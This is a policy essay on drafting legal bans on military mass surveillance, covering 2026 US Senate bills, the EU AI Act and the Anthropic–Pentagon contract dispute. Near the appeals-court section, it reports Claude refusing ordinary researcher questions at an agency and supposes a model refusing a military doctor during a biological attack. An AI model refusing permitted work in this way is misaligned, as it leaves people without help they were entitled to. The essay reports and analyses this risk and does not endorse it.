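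The law of war is more permissive about gathering information. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow armies to take the measures necessary to learn about the enemy and the country. The Fourth Geneva Convention gives civilians in enemy hands, including those in occupied territory, a right to respect for their persons, honour and family life, but it also lets the occupying power impose the control and security measures that the war makes necessary. Neither treaty mentions databases. An occupying army could justify intercepting a suspected bomber's calls much more easily than recording everyone's calls for years, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly did to Palestinians, using Microsoft's cloud.

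The argument about political power applies almost in full to people under occupation. The occupying army controls roads, permits and arrests, and the inhabitants cannot vote it out. In 2004 the International Court of Justice advised that human rights treaties apply in occupied territory, although Israel disputes this. Anyone drafting a ban who accepts the case for protecting citizens therefore has little reason to exclude civilians under occupation.

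The case for a complete ban is weaker for surveillance of foreigners whom a state neither governs nor fights, because the European Court's safeguards could remove much of the danger while preserving useful intelligence. In a war zone, a narrower ban would address the gravest risk by prohibiting armed forces from scoring a whole population and treating a high score as sufficient grounds to attack or detain someone. They could still intercept enemy communications and follow people they had reason to suspect.

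## Drafting a ban on mass surveillance

A ban on mass surveillance must specify which bodies it binds, whom it protects, which data and acts it covers, and when surveillance counts as "mass". It also needs exceptions, someone to approve them, and consequences for a breach. In 2026 several US senators proposed answers in bills on military AI, and comparing their wording shows how easily one phrase can undo a strict rule.

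### The bills and where they stand

Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 17 March 2026. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis". Three other Democratic proposals followed in June. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* has the most detailed surveillance clause. Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* appears to require a warrant. The fourth bill is Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

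None of the four has become law, and all lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their best chance was the annual defence bill. Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her text to be in the Senate version from the start. However, the version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, and the Arms Control Association considers it less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

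The full Senate never debated that version. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Democrats blocked it on 14 July because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Eight days later, the House passed its own version by 219 votes to 206. Its AI provisions include a programme for reporting AI incidents.

At the beginning of December the two chambers had not agreed on a final text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers trying to add unrelated rules on chip exports. The hardest dispute is over total defence spending, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so the surveillance clause may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when the sponsors could reintroduce their bills.

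Two older texts are useful for comparison. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped US police and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal records. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it and it lapsed in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act is law, and its list of prohibited practices has applied since February 2025.

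### Who is bound

The four military bills bind the Pentagon, including the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. This narrow scope has political advantages, because the armed services committees can put the rule in the defence bill and one cabinet member answers for compliance. But work the Pentagon may not do can move to an agency the rule does not bind. The Not For Sale Act partly avoids this problem by covering police and intelligence agencies throughout government.

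The EU act, by contrast, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them, so a private company that analyses phone records for an army is exempt too. The preamble gives two main reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. But international law has no specific rule on AI surveillance, so in practice the exclusion leaves the matter to each government.

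Whether the exclusion applies depends on the system's purpose. If police borrow an army's face-recognition system for ordinary policing, the act applies to that use. This rule prevents a government from avoiding the act by buying everything through its defence ministry, but it also gives officials a reason to describe ordinary policing as national security.

### Who is protected

A ban can protect people based on their location, their nationality, or both. The choice determines whether a US ban covers a foreign student in Ohio and an American on holiday in Paris.

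Slotkin's bill protects everyone in the United States, so it covers a foreign student in the country but not an American tourist abroad. Her office nevertheless describes it in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) as a ban on using AI "to spy on Americans". Gillibrand's bill protects only a "United States person located in the United States", so it covers neither the student nor the tourist. The Not For Sale Act covers both because it protects everyone in the country and US persons abroad.

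Nationality is a poor test for bulk data because phone records do not show it. An analyst looking at 10,000 phones near an American base cannot tell which owners are foreign students without more surveillance. Location is easier to establish, but a location test still needs a rule for doubtful cases. The Coons-Reed bill protects people "reasonably believed to be" in the United States, so an agency that has formed no belief about where a phone is could argue that its owner has no protection. A better rule would presume that people are protected until the agency has evidence that they are outside the country.

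None of these three approaches covers foreigners in territory that US forces occupy. The ban has to include them expressly if its drafter accepts the argument that an occupying army has power over people who cannot vote it out.

### Which data and which acts

Agencies can intercept data, buy it, collect it from public websites or receive it from an ally. A rule that covers only one source encourages them to use another. Slotkin's bill addresses this with the phrase "regardless of the origin of the data used", and the Coons-Reed bill uses the same phrase.

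A ban that covers public data should limit what an agency does with the data. This answers the usual objection, that such a ban would stop an officer from reading a newspaper. The ban should prevent the agency from combining a private citizen's posts, photographs and donations into a file, but not from harmless uses such as reading a senator's published speech.

Gillibrand's bill does this most carefully. It lists eight acts, from acquiring and retaining data to querying, correlating and disseminating it, and prohibits the Pentagon from using AI for any of them if the purpose is to:

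- identify a person across several datasets
- track the person or work out their habits and routines
- map their associations, contacts or movements
- give them a risk score or other prediction
- keep a watchlist entry, dossier or targeting file on them
- select them for investigation or other official attention.

The bill covers matching a phone's night-time location to a property register because doing so identifies a person across datasets. It applies even if each record was innocuous and the analyst obtained both legally, whereas a rule against "collecting" personal data would not cover the matching.

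The Not For Sale Act has that weakness. It forbids certain agencies from obtaining records in exchange for anything of value, but does little about analysis of data they collect for free. The military bills have the reverse weakness, because they restrict only the use of AI. All three published texts use a 2020 definition of AI as, roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An ordinary database query that lists every phone present at a mosque last Friday may not meet that definition, although the result is just as revealing.

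A drafter can close the gap by prohibiting the surveillance itself, whether or not it uses AI. But this turns a clause about military AI into a general surveillance law, which more committees will claim jurisdiction over and more agencies will oppose. If those drawbacks are too great, the clause should at least cover any automated processing.

### When surveillance becomes "mass"

One option is to require special approval whenever an agency analyses data on more than, say, 1,000 people. This rule is easy to check but also easy to avoid, since an agency can process 50,000 phones in 100 batches of 500. It would also let an agency follow a single journalist without special approval, though the agency may have no better reason to follow that journalist than to follow everyone.

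A second option is to ask whether the agency has grounds to suspect each person. None of the three published bills uses the word "mass" in its prohibition. Slotkin's bill and the Coons-Reed bill rely on individual grounds instead. This is the better approach because dividing the data into batches does not create a reason to suspect anyone.

The bills differ on how strong the grounds must be. Slotkin's phrase "individualized, articulable legal basis" resembles the standard for a brief street stop by American police, who need specific facts that they can state. But "legal basis" can also mean a law that permits the activity, so an agency could claim to meet the requirement by citing its general authority to protect military bases. The wording "recorded facts that give reason to suspect this person" would leave less room for that reading.

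The Coons-Reed bill refers to a warrant based on "probable cause of a crime". This wording is much clearer but fits foreign intelligence badly, because FISA orders against foreign agents do not always require evidence of an ordinary crime. A rule that accepted only criminal warrants would need an exception for these orders.

A grounds test also creates a problem after an attack. Investigators may know only that a bomber was in a certain street at noon, and have no reason to suspect any one owner of the 400 phones there. Forbidding a search covering all 400 phones would protect 399 innocent people but lose the bomber, while allowing such searches without limits would expose everyone on any street, on any day. A drafter can allow a search tied to one event, with narrow limits on place and time and a judge's approval.

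### Exceptions and who approves them

Gillibrand's bill would still allow the Pentagon to use AI to defend its computer networks, to protect its forces or conduct counterintelligence, and to analyse people's data with their informed consent. There is a good reason for each exception. Network defenders, for example, have to inspect traffic from strangers because they do not know in advance which messages carry malware.

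The exception for protecting forces is the most likely to be applied too broadly. It permits AI "to identify, assess, or warn of a specific, credible, and articulable threat". The verb "identify" weakens those three conditions, because a base commander could screen every phone in the neighbourhood and argue that this is how to identify a specific threat. The drafter could prevent this by requiring the commander to know of the threat before the search begins and to write it down.

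Another condition in the same bill is ambiguous because of where it is placed. The last of the six items on the list, about selecting people for attention, exempts activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has "a lawful and documented predicate". The exemption probably applies only to that item. If it applies to all six, the Pentagon could also keep dossiers wherever some federal law authorised it and an official had documented a reason. Moving it to its own paragraph would settle the question.

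Whoever approves an exception to the ban has to be able to refuse it. Slotkin's bill names no approver, so an analyst's own judgement might be enough. Gillibrand's bill requires testing, logs and written approval from an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before the Pentagon deploys this kind of software. The Pentagon must also notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment of each category, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. But the official approves the application as a whole, and nobody outside the Pentagon has to approve a search for a particular person.

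A judge is more independent of the agency, but slower. The EU act's rules on live face recognition by police in public places offer a compromise. The act generally forbids the practice but allows it for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person or preventing an imminent threat to life. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use. In an urgent case, police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. A military ban could adopt this arrangement, since nothing in it is specific to policing.

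The Coons-Reed bill requires a privacy assessment for AI that uses certain protected records. However, the section containing this requirement does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Surveillance software is rarely a weapon, so the Pentagon could argue that the systems that most need the assessment are exempt. The bill's ban on surveillance is in a separate subsection and would still apply.

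### What follows a breach

An important strength of Slotkin's bill is that the defence secretary may waive its limits on autonomous weapons but not its limits on surveillance. However, the bill has no enforcement clause, and the surveillance clauses in the Gillibrand and Coons-Reed bills don't specify a penalty. An agency that broke any of these limits would face whatever discipline, lawsuits or congressional scrutiny existing law allows.

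Drafters can choose from several remedies. The Not For Sale Act would bar illegally bought records from use as evidence, which works against police but matters less to an intelligence agency that never intends to go to court. The EU act allows fines on companies of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but fining a defence ministry would mostly move public money between government accounts. A right to sue helps only the few people who learn that they were surveilled.

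Deleting the data and everything derived from it, including any score or target file an analyst has already shared, removes the benefit of the breach. An inspector has to secure the evidence first, or the deletion would also hide the offence. Congress could also write the ban as a limit on spending. American officials who knowingly violate such a limit can face prosecution, and it would cover payments to data brokers as well as spending on an agency's own staff. MeriTalk reports that Schiff's bill would also protect staff who report misuse and give them confidential and anonymous channels for doing so. Outsiders cannot see most of this work, so staff reports may be the most likely way for a breach to be discovered.

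### Words that leave the law unchanged

A ban on "unlawful" surveillance forbids only what is already illegal. Schiff said his bill would protect Americans from "unlawful domestic surveillance" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations*). According to MeriTalk, one of its provisions would prohibit acquiring personal data in violation of federal privacy protections. Restating an existing duty in a new statute may improve reporting or strengthen penalties. But such a provision would not prohibit buying phone location data where no privacy law already does.

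The same problem can arise at the end of a strict clause, as in the Coons-Reed bill. The bill forbids the Pentagon to use AI to monitor or track people without a warrant, but makes an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If the Army buys the locations of phones near a mosque in Ohio and no law prohibits this, its lawyers could claim that the exception covers tracking the phones' owners.

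A judge might reject that argument because it leaves the warrant requirement with almost no effect, and hold instead that the exception covers only activities that a law specifically authorises, such as surveillance under a FISA order. But the prohibition already begins with the words "Except as may be provided in another statute", so this narrower reading makes the second exception largely redundant. Both readings are possible, and a ban should not depend on which one a court prefers. Naming FISA and deleting the general exception would have solved the problem. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, says the bill "prohibits the use of military AI for mass surveillance" and does not mention the exception.

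A ban on "intentional" surveillance of Americans could still allow agencies to collect Americans' messages to foreign targets, because the agencies intend to surveil the foreigners. Section 702 already forbids agencies to target Americans intentionally, yet they collect these messages.

The words "solely" and "primary purpose" could let an agency avoid a ban by citing another purpose. Slotkin's bill prohibits AI used "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as peaceful protest. Officials monitoring a march could say they were also protecting nearby troops. Gillibrand's bill forbids analysing bought or public data for the "primary purpose" of circumventing legal protections, but few agencies are likely to state that as their purpose. The broader prohibition in each bill covers much of what these clauses miss.

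An agency can evade even a clearly worded ban by having someone else do the surveillance. The Pentagon might give its data to Homeland Security and receive a list of suspects in return. It might also buy a finished list from a company that ran the AI itself, then deny having "used" AI. Schiff's restrictions would apply to intelligence, logistics and operational support that the Pentagon gives to other federal agencies. The Not For Sale Act would prevent agencies outside its main ban from passing bought records to police and intelligence services. Neither measure deals fully with contractors or allied governments, so a ban also has to prohibit agencies from requesting, paying for or accepting the results of prohibited surveillance.

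### Four hard cases

The table shows how five texts apply to four cases, assuming that the Pentagon or another army is responsible and, in the first three cases, that the people concerned are Americans in the United States.

| Case | Slotkin | Coons-Reed | Gillibrand | Not For Sale Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A base buys phone locations and uses AI to find regular visitors | Catches the analysis | Probably does not | Catches the analysis, unless there is a specific threat | Catches the purchase if the buyer is a police or intelligence agency | Does not |
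| An analyst searches foreign intercepts for a citizen's name | Unclear | Probably does not | Catches it if AI is used for a listed purpose and no exception applies | Does not | Does not |
| The army scores public posts before a protest | Catches it | Probably does not | Catches it, unless there is a specific threat | Does not | Probably does not |
| Soldiers use face recognition at a checkpoint in occupied territory | Does not | Does not | Does not | Does not | Does not |

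The Slotkin and Gillibrand bills would not stop a military base from buying phone location data for the surrounding area, but they would restrict what software may do with it. The Not For Sale Act would restrict the purchase but not the software's use of the data. Under that act, a base security office that is neither a police nor an intelligence unit could still buy the records, but it could not pass them to such a unit. Combining the two approaches would prevent a complete archive from building up and limit the use of any data the base already held.

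Searching foreign intercepts for a citizen's name may involve neither AI nor "monitoring", so Slotkin's bill might not apply. If a language model then summarises everything the database holds on that person, the result looks much more like a profile. The Coons-Reed bill expressly mentions querying, but only where the Constitution does not permit it. None of the military bills would cover an FBI agent who made the same search, but the warrant rule that campaigners want to add to Section 702 would.

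*Public posts before a protest.* The choice of data matters most in this case. The Not For Sale Act exempts what people have voluntarily published on social media, and the Coons-Reed exception probably covers it because reading public posts is generally legal. Gillibrand's bill prohibits the risk score whatever the data source, but does not cover foreign students among the protesters. The EU act would exempt an army that claimed a national security purpose. If the act did apply, it would forbid using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, but not forecasting who is likely to organise a lawful march.

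*Faces at a checkpoint.* None of the texts covers face scans at a military checkpoint. The American bills protect people in the United States, and the Not For Sale Act also protects US persons abroad, while the EU act excludes the military. Yet a total ban would be hard to defend, because soldiers have a legitimate reason to look for a known bomber. The important issue is whether the army keeps everyone else's scans. If 5,000 people pass each day and it keeps every scan, it will have more than 1.8 million records of their movements after a year. If it compares each face with a list of wanted people and immediately deletes the scans that don't match, it can still stop the bomber without building that archive.

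### A model clause

The following clause is an example that a legislature would have to adapt to its own courts and existing law. Its drawbacks are that it forbids open-ended screening for unknown threats and requires a judge to approve work that some agencies now approve themselves.

| Illustrative wording | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. No armed force or intelligence agency may obtain, search, combine or analyse data to identify, locate, profile or score a protected person without recorded facts that give reason to suspect that person. | The rule covers every step from collection to inference and does not depend on a definition of AI. Small batches do not avoid it. |
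| 2. Protected persons are people in the state's territory, its citizens and residents anywhere, and people in territory its forces occupy. If a person may be in either territory, the agency must presume that they are protected. | Phone records rarely show nationality. People under occupation cannot vote out the army that watches them. |
| 3. This applies to intercepted, bought, public and shared data. | An agency cannot avoid the rule by changing its source. |
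| 4. An agency may (a) act with a person's informed consent; (b) inspect traffic to defend its own networks; (c) compare people at a checkpoint or guarded entrance with a list of individually suspected people, if it immediately deletes the data on everyone else; and (d) search records from a limited place and time in connection with a particular attack or a specific threat that it has already recorded. | Soldiers can look for a known bomber, and investigators can search for an unknown one after an attack. Neither exception permits a permanent record of everyone. |
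| 5. An independent judge must approve the grounds under part 1 and any search under part 4(d) in advance. In an emergency a senior officer may approve them for 24 hours. If the judge refuses, the agency must stop and delete the results. | Someone outside the agency can refuse, but urgent work does not have to wait. |
| 6. An agency may not ask, pay or help anyone else to do what this clause forbids, or use the results. | The work cannot move to a contractor, another agency or an ally. |
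| 7. No public money may pay for prohibited surveillance. After a breach, an independent inspector secures the evidence, and the agency deletes the data and everything derived from it and informs the legislature within 30 days. People affected may sue. | Officials risk personal consequences, and the agency keeps no benefit from the breach. |
| 8. If software has scored someone anywhere as a suspected fighter, armed forces may attack or detain that person only on other evidence that would be sufficient without the score. | Foreigners in a war zone need protection from the gravest kind of error even where parts 1 to 7 do not cover them. A ban on relying "solely" on a score would let an officer add one trivial fact. |

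## Putting the limits into supply contracts

A legislature may take years to pass a clause like that one, but a company that sells AI to an army can put limits into its next contract if the army agrees. Anthropic had such limits in its terms for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, until the Pentagon demanded their removal. The resulting dispute led to two conflicting court rulings in 2026.

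### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history since then, most of which is undisputed. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

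In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so new contracts with suppliers such as Google and xAI would need it too.

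Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

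Amodei refused in his public statement of 26 February and gave a different reason for each exception. On weapons, he argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without people. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to improve the models' reliability. He objected to mass surveillance itself as incompatible with democratic values, and argued that it was still legal in some cases only because the law had not caught up with AI.

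This difference affects how long each limit should last. Better test results could resolve the objection to weapons, so a contract could let the weapons limit expire once a model passes an agreed test. The surveillance limit would have to stay until the law changed, because better models would build more accurate profiles and make the problem worse.

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes.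 Negotiations continued, however, and the next day Emil Michael, the under secretary conducting them, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for "any lawful use"

An any-lawful-use term lets a government use a product for every purpose the law allows. US law and policy are permissive about the two uses in dispute. No court has yet required a warrant for an agency that buys Americans' phone location data, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. A supplier that accepts the term without further limits has no contractual ground to object to either practice. The government can also loosen the term without the supplier's agreement by changing its own policies. Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, four months after the dispute.

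The Pentagon's main argument is that decisions about military use should rest with a president, whom voters can remove, rather than with the head of a software company, whom they can't. There is also the practical difficulty that if ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a staff officer would have to know which model a program was running before asking it anything. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential tool.

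Michael went further in a memorandum of 2 March, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception.

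However, a limit that both sides accept in advance does not give the supplier a veto over operations, because the Pentagon would know about it before signing and could buy another product for the excluded work. Using another product is harder when one is much better than the rest or when the armed forces have already built their systems around it. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the military went on using it in the Iran war after the talks had failed. Such dependence gives a buyer good reason to demand that the service not be interrupted, but less reason to demand unrestricted use.

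Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it cannot see the questions that staff ask, alter the model or switch it off, so the evidence does not support the fear of a sudden shutdown. A new version has to pass the Pentagon's own tests before it replaces the old one. In court, the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models. Its lawyers argued instead that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On that argument, a supplier could hide something in a new version. Testing may miss a hidden fault in any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others.

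### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the case about section 3252, a procurement statute from 2010. She suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. It also ruled that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond first. Lin found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under the statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. She relied heavily on the government's own words, including Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had increased partly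 because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The threat to use the Defense Production Act also undermined the government's case because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. Later talks with the company about Mythos, a model that agencies wanted for cyber defence, weakened the case further.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits, and the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier. As Guariglia notes, she also left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. Her ruling protects a supplier that argues for its limits in public, but may not help one that suffers for refusing a contract term privately.

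The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges refused to suspend it while the case continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

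FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, and the majority held that this requires no hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority believed Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain operations even if the company has no access to the model after delivery. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would violate its terms.

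Both incidents look less serious in the California record. The first apparently happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. The second seems to have begun with an unnamed executive's remark to a contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

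The first incident still illustrates a real danger. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous germs might refuse to help a military doctor during a biological attack, even if nobody at the company intended it. Testing for such refusals before deployment would address the danger more directly than excluding the supplier. But the appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

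| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Hostile intent needed | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice and a chance to respond | Anthropic should have had both beforehand | What it received was sufficient |
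| Result | The court permanently blocked this designation | The exclusion from Pentagon contracts stands |

The different wording of the statutes explains why Anthropic could win one case and lose the other, but not why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive after looking at largely the same events. The dissenting judge in Washington thought that FASCSA, too, required malicious intent, and would have ruled for Anthropic.

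On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

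In practice, the exclusion is less clear than the ruling. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and "battlefield management applications". That description is much broader than the two exceptions in the court record.

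Anthropic can probably survive losing this business, since it had listed its shares the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, but a smaller supplier might not. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the decision could turn a tool against hostile or compromised suppliers into one against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with military requirements. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would also be a supply chain risk. Unless the full court decides otherwise, a supplier that insists on a limit could lose business with both the Pentagon and other Pentagon contractors.

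### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified systems on 27 February, hours after the government acted against Anthropic. The company announced three "red lines" in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI would not allow its technology to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It argued that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's earlier contract. It also asked the Pentagon to offer other companies the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

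OpenAI's published contract language is weaker than the company's red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes" and then adds limits. The Pentagon may not use the system to direct weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 accepts judgement exercised before launch, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that no policy requires human control of an approved autonomous weapon, and that the limit therefore does not apply to it. Anthropic's former terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare whether or not Pentagon policy allowed it.

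The original surveillance wording had a similar weakness. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", which left room for constrained monitoring and for the argument that data anyone can buy is not private. The Intercept (2026) reports that stricter terms followed widespread criticism of the agreement's vagueness. OpenAI published them on 2 March. The amended contract prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

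This is a substantial improvement because it covers purchased data, which US statutes mostly leave alone. It also records how the Pentagon understands the limit, which would make it harder to claim a narrower meaning later. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave the same gap as they would in a statute for Americans' messages to foreign targets, and the limit covers only "U.S. persons and nationals".

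OpenAI says the Pentagon also "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement, but that promise does not appear in the contract wording OpenAI quotes. If it is only an assurance given during the talks, OpenAI may find it hard to enforce.

OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen it. In the published excerpts, only Directive 3000.09 is dated, 25 January 2023. The statutes have years in their names, but that does not stop later amendments from applying. The weapons limit refers to whatever law or policy "requires", without a date. The full contract may resolve this, but a drafter who wants this protection should state it explicitly.

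The contract's technical safeguards are more unusual than its wording. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud. OpenAI runs its own safety software on them, including classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden uses, and OpenAI can update these classifiers. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

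OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which its contract does not allow. This argument works well for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less well for a system with a working connection, because a model in the cloud could select targets and pass them to a weapon. Cloud access is also what a decision-support system needs to give an officer a list of targets. If the officer approves the list without checking it, the contract's weapons limit may never apply, because a person formally made each decision.

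| | Anthropic's terms up to February 2026 | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| What the supplier can see | No direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model | Use that its classifiers and cleared staff can observe |
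| What the supplier can change after delivery | Nothing | Its safety software |

As the last row shows, OpenAI can change software that affects a running service, whereas Anthropic could not change a model it had delivered. The Pentagon's choice of OpenAI therefore suggests that it objected less to a supplier's technical ability to interfere during an operation than to a supplier's claim to forbid lawful uses, though it may simply have trusted OpenAI more.

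### How little a supplier may see

Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual, according to Lin's order. The company had no technical means to enforce them and would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. Military secrecy makes breaches harder to detect, but even a supplier that runs its customer's data centre may know very little about what the customer does there.

Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after employees and the press had raised concerns, the company said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms, but that it could not see what customers do on their own servers. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed the matter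 again, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and in September disabled some storage and AI services for the unit.

Microsoft said it respected the customer's privacy by examining only its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry used, and not the stored data. Those records existed before the journalists published anything, but they did not show what was in the files. Cutting off the service did not delete the recordings, which the unit reportedly moved out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the first article appeared.

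OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff could reveal more than billing records do, since they can work with the content of requests, but only content that passes through the model. Suppose an analyst uploads a list of 400 numbered phones and asks which ones were at the same place on three Fridays. Without knowing where the list came from, neither a classifier nor an engineer can tell whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to worshippers at a mosque in Ohio.

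### People who never signed

The people these limits protect are not parties to the contract, so an American whose phone records an agency analyses could rarely sue over a breach of the supplier's terms. The supplier can also give up a limit to win a new contract if it is valuable enough. EFF supported Anthropic in court, but Guariglia does not want people's exposure to surveillance to depend on private agreements like these.

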